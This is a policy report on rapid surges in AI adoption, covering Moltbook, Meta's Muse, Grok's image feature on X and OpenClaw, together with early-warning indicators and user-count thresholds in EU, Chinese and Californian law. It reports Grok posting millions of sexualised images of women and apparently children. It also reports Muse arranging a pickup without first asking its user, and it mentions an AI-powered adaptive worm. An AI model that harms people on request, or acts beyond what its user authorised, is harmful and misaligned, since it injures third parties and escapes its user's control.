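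On 31 January the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. It contained login keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which included passwords to other services. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register accounts, so a short script could create millions. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was AI.

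De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October. Their figures give a much smaller picture:

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents on the homepage, February | More than 2.8 million |
| Registered agents, about 1 February | 1.5 million |
| Agents that ever posted or commented, to October | 185,000 |
| Agents active in the busiest week | 124,000 |
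| Human owners, about 1 February | 17,000 |

The number of active agents fell more than tenfold after the launch, and by autumn only a few tens of new ones joined each day. De Marzo and colleagues call the initial burst a "launch transient". A network that had passed its critical mass would have kept its members if its value and cost had stayed the same.

The agents' conversations may explain why this one did not. *MoltNet* (2026), which tracked 148,000 agents for a month, found that they responded strongly to votes and adopted each community's norms, but engaged little with one another's points. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site only superficially imitated human online behaviour. Votes may lead an agent to post more, but its owner gains little from the extra posts and may be paying a language-model company for each one.

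Scripts, press attention and owners' curiosity drove the surge in Moltbook accounts, not network effects. Network effects may have contributed to activity in the first weeks, when agents had plenty of fresh posts to answer, but they weren't strong enough to sustain it. Moltbook also didn't start OpenClaw's rise, since most of the 85,000 stars that Palo Alto Networks counted came before the site's launch or within two days of it.

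### Muse, from September 2026

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent with its own app, on 8 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* reports Sensor Tower's estimate that it passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done. ChatGPT's app had about 3.7 million in its first 40 days. The comparison makes Muse's launch look stronger than it was, because people had already been using ChatGPT on its website for almost six months when OpenAI released the app in May 2023.

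Sensor Tower also estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39% in the first part of October. It rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands by number of ads seen. The last app to reach 10 million downloads as quickly was Threads, another Meta product, in July 2023. People could join Threads with their existing Instagram accounts.

Advertising can produce downloads without use, so retention matters more than downloads. About 30% of American users returned seven days after installing Muse, compared with an average of 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. After 14 days the figures were 23% and 16%. Muse had 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, 15% more than a week earlier, and at that rate the number would double in about five weeks. People evidently found some value in the app, though its retention may also be high because the keenest people tend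 to install a new product first.

The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data from the weeks after launch. Each week, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction, and more than 4 million used it in some way. An agent can act without a new instruction each time, which may explain part of the gap. Matt Robb, a Toronto man selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, let Muse answer buyers' messages, and it arranged a pickup at his building without asking him first. Meta's review found no breach of its privacy controls.

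Muse was useful to Robb because so many buyers were already on Marketplace. This network effect belongs to Marketplace, and it would have been just as strong if Robb had been the only person using Muse. Meta could use it to launch a new product, whereas a start-up with the same agent would have had to find buyers elsewhere. Network effects of its own did not drive Muse's surge, which is better explained by heavy advertising and access to Meta's existing services. Such effects could arise if many buyers and sellers started using agents that could negotiate with one another directly.

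### Sexualised images on X, December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, the social network Musk also owns. In late December 2025 X added a feature that let people edit any picture on the site with Grok in one click. Users began asking it to undress women in photographs, often in public replies to the women's own posts, and Grok posted the results where anyone could see them.

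The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images that Grok posted in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children. From a sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both estimates rely on software to classify the images, but either one means about 200,000 or more sexualised images a day.

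X's network effect made the harm much worse. The photographs were on the site, as were the people in them and an audience that included the victims' friends and colleagues. If people had used a similar tool privately, fewer would have seen the images it made or learned to ask for them.

Musk's posts and the new one-click feature explain the timing of the 14-fold jump in use over nine days, since X's membership did not grow that much. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users then copied one another's requests, which were visible to everyone. Network effects partly drove the surge. They account for how far the images spread, while the new feature and imitation account for the jump in use. Grok's total audience is also uncertain. The News in Data reports 117 million monthly users as of March 2026, from a company filing that does not explain how it counts people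 who use Grok inside X.

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to make images with Grok in public replies. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

### Who responded, and how quickly

The table counts days from launch for ChatGPT, from 27 January for Moltbook, and from 29 December for the images on X. For OpenClaw, it counts from around 22 January, a week before Palo Alto Networks published its warning.

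| Surge | Who responded | Days | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy's data protection authority | 120 | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data |
| OpenClaw | China's industry ministry | 14 | Issued a warning |
| OpenClaw | Dutch data protection authority | 21 | Issued a formal warning |
| OpenClaw | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | 53 | Issued a caution |
| Moltbook | Wiz, a private company | 4 | Told the operator about the exposed database |
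| Images on X | India's IT ministry | 4 | Gave X 72 hours to report on its action |
| Images on X | Indonesia's government | 12 | Blocked Grok |
| Images on X | Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator | 14 | Opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Images on X | California's attorney general | 16 | Opened an investigation |
| Images on X | European Commission | 28 | Opened proceedings that could lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

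Muse has no row because EconoTimes, writing 43 days after its launch, mentions only Meta's own review.

The Italian order came 10 days after a data breach at OpenAI and relied on privacy law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April 2023, by which time it had made changes that satisfied the authority. The authorities that took binding action over the images on X also used existing powers, and no new law was ready in time for any of these surges.

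Warnings came faster than most legal action, but they seem to have had little effect on OpenClaw. The Chinese ministry told organisations to check whether their copies were open to the internet. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority warned people against using OpenClaw and similar agents because of the risk of data breaches and account takeovers. According to Freshfields, the security firm Censys had found more than 21,000 copies exposed to the internet. *ASTELD* reports that by late March checks found about 500,000, of which more than 15,000 had known flaws that attackers could exploit. The two counts may use different methods, but the number of exposed copies is very unlikely to have fallen.

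An authority that wanted to do more would have had trouble finding someone it could order to stop the spread, because OpenClaw's code was public and an order against its developer would not have removed the copies already on people's computers. China had more control over institutions than over individuals. Government agencies and state-owned companies told staff not to install the agent on work devices, while MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) describes enthusiasm among individuals, companies and even local governments. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that a national vulnerability database followed with a list of "six dos and six don'ts" on 11 March. By then, the OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) had recorded data leaks, fraud and attackers taking control of systems.

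The response to the images on X was faster and stronger, partly because the harm was public and X was a single company that regulators already dealt with. Even so, Indonesia's block came after the 11 days in which Grok made an estimated 3 million sexualised images. India's order came on the fourth day and did not stop the images.

Ofcom could investigate X because British law covers social networks. It could not use the same law to investigate how people made illegal images in Grok's separate app, because of how the law treats chatbots. In June 2025, Parliament had also approved a new offence of creating intimate images of adults without consent, but the government had not yet brought it into force. On 12 January, two weeks into the surge, ministers announced that they would do so.

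## Signs that a surge is coming

An agency can look for signs of a coming surge in a product's growth curve, in fluctuations in its user numbers, or in how each new user attracts others. Growth curves need the least data, but they don't reliably predict when a surge will happen. Fluctuations can look normal right up to the surge. Measuring how new users attract others gives better evidence, but the company usually holds the data.

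### Fitting a growth curve

Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published the most widely used model for forecasting sales of new products in 1969. In the Bass model, some people adopt on their own initiative and others because existing users influence them:

share of remaining non-users who adopt in each period = p + q × share already using

The number p covers advertising and personal initiative, and q covers imitation and word of mouth. New adoptions per period rise, peak and then fall as non-users run out. If p and q are yearly rates, the peak comes after:

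years to peak = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, adoption peaks after 9 years. With q = 0.3 it peaks after 11. The two curves are hard to tell apart in the early years, when an agency would want to know which one it is on:

| Years since launch | Share using if q = 0.4 | Share using if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 10.7% |
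| 9 | 48.8% | 33.0% |

After two years the gap is 0.3 percentage points, too small to detect in a survey with a one-point margin of error. An error in p also matters, because raising p from 0.01 to 0.03 moves the peak from year 9 to year 6, and both values are typical of past products.

The forecaster also has to guess the size of the market, because the model expresses adoption as a share of the people who will eventually adopt. The Bass model has no critical mass. As long as p is above zero, use climbs until it fills the market, so the model cannot predict that a product will fail.

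Other S-shaped curves have similar problems. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that such a curve combines growth that feeds on itself with a brake that strengthens as the market fills. Early data show the growth rate but almost nothing about the brake. They drew four curves with final levels from 0.5 to 5, each braking only after it reached half its final level. The curves were identical until the lowest began to flatten, so even perfect early data could not have told them apart. Something similar can happen with real products if the enthusiasts who adopt first behave differently from everyone else.

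Forecasts from these curves also tend to place the slowdown too early. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues show that forecasters kept predicting that the peak was near while production kept rising. They also cite a paper from July 2020 that predicted a worldwide total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

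*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with random errors. The review warns that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It advises forecasters to prefer the estimate with the highest ceiling. Some researchers it cites don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve reaches its midpoint.

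This bias is dangerous for oversight because a forecast of slower growth could lead an agency to put off hiring. An agency seldom needs to know the ceiling, since the lead-time formula uses the growth rate, which the agency can estimate from early data, and the scale at which it expects trouble. Assuming that growth will continue at its present rate for the next few doublings is therefore safer for planning than fitting an S-curve. This assumption still overestimates the time available when a product is just above its critical mass, as the earlier example showed.

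### Early-warning statistics

Ecologists have tried to detect sudden change without forecasting a curve. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggests that systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the climate may give similar signals before they tip into a new state. The best-studied signal is that, near some tipping points, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. The effects of successive disturbances then overlap, so measurements vary more and each is more like the one before.

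The effect on variance can be large. Suppose random shocks arrive in every period, and a share λ of each disturbance remains one period later:

variance of the system = variance of the shocks / (1 − λ²)

If half of each shock remains from one period to the next, the system's variance is about 1.3 times that of the shocks. If 90% remains, it is about 5.3 times, and if 99% remains, about 50 times.

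The signal has worked in a real ecosystem. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The paper reports warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The researchers had two advantages that an agency watching a new app lacks. They were pushing the lake slowly towards a change they expected, and the neighbouring lake showed them what normal variation looked like.

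A more basic difficulty is that a network can take off without first becoming unstable. In the critical-mass model, suppose the price is 0.16 and 5% of people join in a burst. None of them finds the service worth the price, so they all leave in the next round. If the price falls to 0.06, the critical mass drops from 20% to about 6.4%, but a burst of 5% still disappears in one round, so user numbers fluctuate exactly as before even though the network is much closer to takeoff. If a launch then brings in 7% of people at once, use rises to 14%, 58% and 90% in the next three rounds.

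In this model, non-use stays stable until enough people start using AI at about the same time. A product launch, a celebrity's post or a new button in a popular app is a shock from outside the network, and the network's fluctuations need not change beforehand. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reports the same limitation in ecology, where systems should not be expected to recover more slowly from small disturbances before a large external shock or a chance jump. It cites a study of 25 abrupt climate changes in the last ice age that found no sign of slower recovery. Slower recovery can also be a false alarm, because a system that changes smoothly can recover more slowly without ever tipping. In one population model, variance falls before a collapse instead of rising.

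The statistics could work better for a mature network that is close to losing its users. At a price of 0.16, the network's stable size is 80%, and a small disturbance shrinks by three quarters in one round. At 0.24, the stable size is 60% and the disturbance shrinks by only a third. Close to 0.25, the network hardly recovers. A regulator planning to impose a fee on a large platform might therefore learn something from the platform's fluctuations.

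They might also work where a product is partly useful on its own and its price falls gradually, because in Cabral's model the small network eventually becomes unstable. But the model assumes that adopters never leave, so any extra adopters would stay and there would be no recovery time to measure.

Noisy data are another problem. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates American survey results in which AI use among health care and social assistance businesses fell from 21.6% to 18.6% and returned to 21.8% within four weeks in early 2026. Businesses probably did not drop AI and readopt it that quickly. Different businesses answer each time, which alone can make the numbers jump. Boettiger and colleagues report that tests based on slower recovery often fail at the levels of noise common in field data.

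### Watching the loop itself

A more direct approach is to measure whether each round of growth makes the next round bigger. Invitations are the simplest example:

new users per existing user = invitations sent per user × share of invitations that succeed

If each user sends five invitations and one in ten succeeds, each user brings in half a user. A thousand users bring in 500, who bring in 250, and growth stops near 2,000 total users. If one in four succeeds, each user brings in 1.25 others, and the number of new users doubles about every three rounds. Raising the success rate from 18% to 22% increases the number each user brings in from 0.9 to 1.1, which is enough for growth to sustain itself instead of fading.

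People may accept invitations only because they are copying others, so successful invitations can predict a surge without showing a network effect. Retention, the share of new users who stay, is better evidence of the cause. Later groups of users are normally less keen, so if a larger share of them stays, either the product has improved or the larger network has made it more useful. Comparing places can distinguish these causes, because a software improvement usually reaches every city at once, while a local network effect raises retention mainly where many people already use the product.

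To test for a local network effect in ride-hailing, an agency can check whether waits fall as the fleet grows, and then whether shorter waits bring in more riders at the same fare. If each new city grows faster than the last, that is a good warning of a surge but weak evidence of a local network effect, since a car in Phoenix does not shorten waits in Atlanta. Later cities may grow faster because the company has more money, a better-known name or more practice at launching.

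Default installation leaves no early growth to observe, so an agency can get advance warning only by learning of the company's plans.

The table gives rough warning times. Nobody has measured most of them, and they depend on how quickly the product spreads.

| Indicator | Data source | Who holds the data | Likely warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits fall as the fleet grows | Trip records with request and pickup times | Ride companies and regulators that collect trip records | Months |
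| Each new city grows faster than the last | Weekly trips in each city since launch | Company, sometimes a regulator | Months, if the company launches in one city at a time |
| Retention rises with network size | Account activity, grouped by joining date | Company | One to three months |
| Each user brings in more than one other | Invitation and sign-up logs | Company | Days to weeks |
| Plug-ins and their downloads multiply | Public code registries | Anyone | Four to eight months in one example |
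| More businesses plan to use the product | Business surveys | Statistical agencies | Up to six months |
| App downloads jump | Estimates of app-store downloads | Research firms | Little, because the surge may already have begun |
| A large platform plans default installation | Release plans and contracts with device makers | Company | Weeks to months if the company tells the agency, otherwise none |

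Companies hold most of the data that would show a feedback loop early. EU law requires online platforms to publish user counts, but only every six months.

### Monitoring agents through their tools

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, has built a monitor that uses public data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracks tools that let an agent do things such as read a calendar, run code or send money. Developers publish many of these tools on "servers" that follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software.

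Stein collected 73,338 possible servers, mainly from GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Stein then removed duplicates, projects with no stars, entries without clearly described tools, and entries that a language model rejected, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked the model's labels for 100 tools and agreed with 81% of them.

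The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a project with the Bank of England, found that the number of public tools for AI agents rose 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million, doubling about every seven or eight weeks. Tools for acting on other systems rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in just over a year.

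Stein gives one example of how much warning this could provide. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar tool on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot about four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI did so about eight months later, in August. But Stein chose the example knowing that both companies had added such tools, and it does not show how many other early tools were never followed by a company version.

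The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers and count installations, not uses. They leave out ready-made connectors inside chatbots, where many ordinary people would get such tools, so the monitor mostly shows what developers are trying. The number of tools can also rise without more demand because AI has made them easier to write. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% to 62% between January 2025 and February 2026.

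The monitor may become less informative as agents improve. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a web browser for almost anything. General-purpose tools like browsers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

### Surveys and company data

The United States Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. The sample is 1.2 million businesses, and the bureau contacts 200,000 of them at a time (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). About 20,000 answered each survey in late 2025. Kent Applied's table shows use rising from 17.3% of businesses in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, a rate that would double use in about 21 months.

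The question about plans has worked well as a forecast. Allen found that use in mid-2025 matched what businesses had planned at the start of the year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 22% of businesses surveyed around the turn of 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. The actual figure between May and July was 20% to 22%. However, growth was steady in both periods, so neither shows whether the question can predict a surge, and businesses cannot plan to use products that have not been released.

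Changes to the survey have made the trend harder to follow. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau then broadened it to any business function, and the reported rate jumped from about 10% to about 17%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. On the broader question, their use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. An agency that had relied on the chart might have concluded that growth had ended.

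A federal shutdown also stopped survey data collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey's question about AI use. The share of businesses reporting use barely changed, from 24.2% to 25.0%, but more answered that they did not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

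Surveys taken at about the same time give very different levels of use:

| Survey, around the end of 2025 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Share of businesses using AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Share of workers whose employer uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | 78% |

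Allen attributes most of the difference to whom the surveys sample and what they count. Most American businesses are tiny, and the under 1% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56% of workers. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the wording of the questions, the mix of firms and who answers. The choice of survey can also reverse a comparison. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) notes that surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms find the opposite.

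An agency looking for a surge should compare each survey only with its own earlier results. It also needs to know how much people use AI, because a survey of adoption would miss any growth in use among people who already use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, and 12% used it daily.

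AI developers can measure use more directly, and some publish reports on it. Stein's comparison of these reports shows that they are hard to combine. Computing and mathematical work made up 6.5% of use in Microsoft's Bing Copilot, about 37% in ChatGPT, and 58% on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The figures cover different periods, and some count conversations while OpenRouter's counts tokens, the units of text that models process. Each company also chooses when to publish, so its reports may help an agency understand a surge but come too late to give warning of it.

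Estimates of app downloads arrive faster. Sensor Tower's estimates showed Muse's growth within weeks of its launch. But download estimates miss people who use a chatbot on its website or install an agent such as OpenClaw from a code repository.

### False alarms and forgotten failures

An indicator that rises before most surges may also rise for many products that never surge. Suppose an agency watches 1,000 new AI products, of which 10 will surge. Its indicator flags 8 of those 10 and 5% of the others, so the agency gets about 58 alarms and 8 are right. With a stricter threshold that flags 5 of the 10 surges and 1% of the rest, it gets about 15 alarms and a third are right, but it misses half the surges.

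The better level depends on what the agency does when an alarm goes off. If it only writes to the company to ask for weekly user numbers, 50 unnecessary letters do little harm compared with missing three more surges. If an alarm led to a ban or a cap, 50 companies would be restricted unnecessarily. Boettiger and colleagues similarly argue that balancing missed events against false alarms is an economic question as well as a statistical one. An alarm about Moltbook would have been false as a sign of lasting growth, but a letter asking how many people owned its agents would still have been useful.

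The agency also has to know how often failed products set off the same alarm, and it cannot learn this from the histories of successes such as Uber and ChatGPT. If 20% of failures in the example set off the alarm instead of 5%, there would be 198 false alarms, and only about 4% of all alarms would be right.

Public registries record when a developer published each tool, so researchers can include some tools that failed. But Stein's collection excludes projects without a star, which are probably the most likely to have failed. An agency could avoid this by listing products when they launch and recording the use of all of them, including those that close, after one, three and six months. A few hundred launches would give a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate within a year. Estimating how many surges the indicator detects would take much longer, because surges are rare.

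## Rules that take effect when use passes a threshold

A scale trigger is a legal rule that imposes duties once use passes a stated number. New York, for example, requires a licence for ride-hailing companies that dispatch 10,000 trips in a day. Lawmakers who write a scale trigger have to decide what to count, who counts it and how often, who declares that a company has crossed the threshold, and how long the company then has to comply. A fast-growing product can get much larger between counts, before the declaration, or before the compliance deadline.

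Some laws that apply to AI count users, while others measure the computing power that went into a model:

| Law | What it counts | Line | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Risk assessments, yearly audits and data access for researchers, once the European Commission designates the service |
| EU AI Act | Business users in the EU registered to use a model | 10,000 | A presumption that the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market |
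| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Registered users, or monthly users | 1 million, or 100,000 | A security assessment |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Monthly visitors or users | 1 million | A free tool for detecting AI content, and labels on images, video and audio |
| California's SB 53 | Computing power used in training, and yearly revenue | 10^26 operations, and $500 million | Safety duties, which are heavier for companies above both lines |

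### How the 45 million line works

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 33, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, those duties apply only after the Commission designates the service. Companies publish their user counts every six months. The Commission can rely on those counts, ask for more data or use other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by refusing to publish its count.

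A designated company has four months to comply. If its service stays below 45 million users for a full year, the Commission ends the designation. Article 33 sets no deadline for the Commission's own decision.

The published count is an average over six months, which makes a fast-growing service look smaller than it is:

| Doubling time | Average as a share of the latest month | Users in the latest month when the average reaches 45 million |
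|---|---|---|
| One month | 33% | 137 million |
| Three months | 61% | 74 million |
| Six months | 76% | 59 million |
| One year | 87% | 52 million |

A service could also pass the line just after one count and continue for months before the next.

### ChatGPT: 14 months from count to duty

OpenAI publishes an EU user count for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web, but not for ChatGPT as a whole. The first two counts come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

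| Count | Average monthly EU users | Doubling time since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | About 3 months |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | 4 months |
| Published in April 2026 | 159.1 million | 15 months |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 27 months |

The count of 120.4 million was the first above the line. Euronews (2025) reported it the day after OpenAI published it. The rest of the timeline ran as follows:

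| Date | What happened | Days since the first count above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes the count of 120.4 million | 0 |
| 2 February 2026 | The Commission says it aims to finish by the end of March | 104 |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes the count of 159.1 million, with the Commission still undecided | 188 |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT as a very large online search engine | 314 |
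| End of December 2026 | The additional duties begin | About 436 |

The Commission's decision therefore took more than twice as long as the four months OpenAI has to comply. The designation relied on OpenAI's own user figure, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so the number of users was never in doubt. The harder question was how to classify ChatGPT. Stieffatre (2026), in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, quoted a Commission source who thought it resembled a search engine because it can send people to websites. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued it was a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. The Commission eventually called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

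The Commission could probably have answered that question earlier. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they had set out ways to designate ChatGPT three years before the designation happened. They also report that the Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. If the Commission had settled the category when the count was 11.2 million, it would have had only the number left to check in October 2025.

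EU use of ChatGPT search doubled in just under four months between the counts for March and September 2025. At that rate, a 14-month process would have had to start when the service had about 3.5 million EU users for the duties to begin at 45 million. Article 33 does not let the Commission designate a service that small, so the duties will begin when use is more than four times the threshold. If growth was steady, monthly use passed 45 million in early 2025, almost two years before the duties begin.

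It is also unclear which uses of ChatGPT the duties that come with designation cover. OpenAI will have to assess risks, including those to elections, public health and minors, and vetted researchers will be able to request data. But most people's conversations with ChatGPT do not necessarily involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its assessment, though the Commission has not yet decided.

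Enforcement takes even longer. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). But early designation can save much of this time. X was already a designated platform when Grok began producing sexualised images there, and the Commission opened proceedings within 28 days.

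### Undercounting and counting by feature

Companies have some freedom in how they count active users. The Commission may set a binding method but has only issued guidance. In a case brought by the fashion retailer Zalando, the EU's General Court ruled that anyone who sees a platform's content is an active user, even without registering or buying anything. Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the court accepted minimum visit lengths of 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. The court thought overcounting would not harm a threshold-based system, whereas undercounting would defeat the law's purpose.

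The same court annulled the supervisory fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had not first set its method for counting users in a formal act. The court gave the Commission a year to do so, and the Commission appealed. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, reported in February 2026 that the Commission had made the task a lower priority.

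The lack of a method for counting users matters most for services close to the threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, declared 46.6 million users, and a slightly stricter definition of a visit might have kept it below the threshold. The messaging service Telegram declared 41 million in 2024. Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* reported that the Commission's research department was trying to work out the true number. The Commission later told the European Parliament that it had not designated Telegram and that it looks closely at platforms whose user numbers are growing. Even a 50% error would not have changed the outcome for ChatGPT, because its first count above the threshold was almost three times that number.

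Under the law, a company's total use can also grow well past 45 million users while each part stays below that number. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on one feature of a much larger service, Channels, which broadcasts to large audiences and had 51.7 million users (Lacourt 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). Counting by feature keeps private messages out of a law about public content, but it can delay duties for a product whose use is spread across several functions. New York avoided a similar problem by adding together all the dispatch bases that share a brand.

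### Business users in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", or risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model after weighing the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of registered end-users. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

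Passing 10,000 business users does not impose the duties by itself, because the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria. The number is also a crude measure of exposure, since a shop with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, so that a regulator could measure it. The paper focuses mainly on bias. A slight political slant does little in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions, even if the model is far from the most capable. Under the proposal, every company that offers a model to many users would report its number of monthly users to the regulator, which would add up the numbers.

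The main difficulty is counting people who use a model through someone else's product. A start-up may connect its app to a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model's developer then sees one customer, even if the app has a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the start-up report its user numbers as well, but they leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports. They reject public figures such as downloads and GitHub stars as measures of use. They also reject surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

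The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### User lines in China and California

China's rules cover AI services that imitate human personalities or form emotional relationships with users. The government published a draft on 27 December 2025, with thresholds of 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the technology site techdatorom (2025). Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). China Daily reports that the final measures include security assessments, though their thresholds may differ from the draft's. The measures took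 effect 200 days after the draft was published, less than half the time between ChatGPT's first user count above the EU threshold and its first additional duties.

Whether a service passes a threshold can depend on what the rule counts. Moltbook had enough registered and active agents to exceed both thresholds in the Chinese draft. But only about 17,000 people owned those agents, so a rule that counted people would not have covered the site.

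California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. In 2025 the legislature moved its start date from January to August 2026. No agency has to designate a company, which removes the step that took the Commission 314 days. However, the law does not require companies to publish user numbers, so the officials who enforce it have to find out which companies pass the threshold.

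### Computing power and revenue

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts heavier duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act defines frontier models by how much money and computing power it takes to train them.

Duties tied to a computing threshold can begin before a surge, an advantage over a user count, because the developer knows how much computing power it used before anyone outside has tried the model. Revenue is a slower measure because it covers the previous year, and it can miss free products entirely. OpenClaw, for example, spread widely while the start-ups built around it earned little.

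In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that computing thresholds cannot account for AI agents, because an agent's danger depends largely on what it can do and where people use it. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its setting and the tools it uses. One of their examples is an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models, running on local machines, to power a computer worm that adapted as it spread and did not need a large company or a large number of users.

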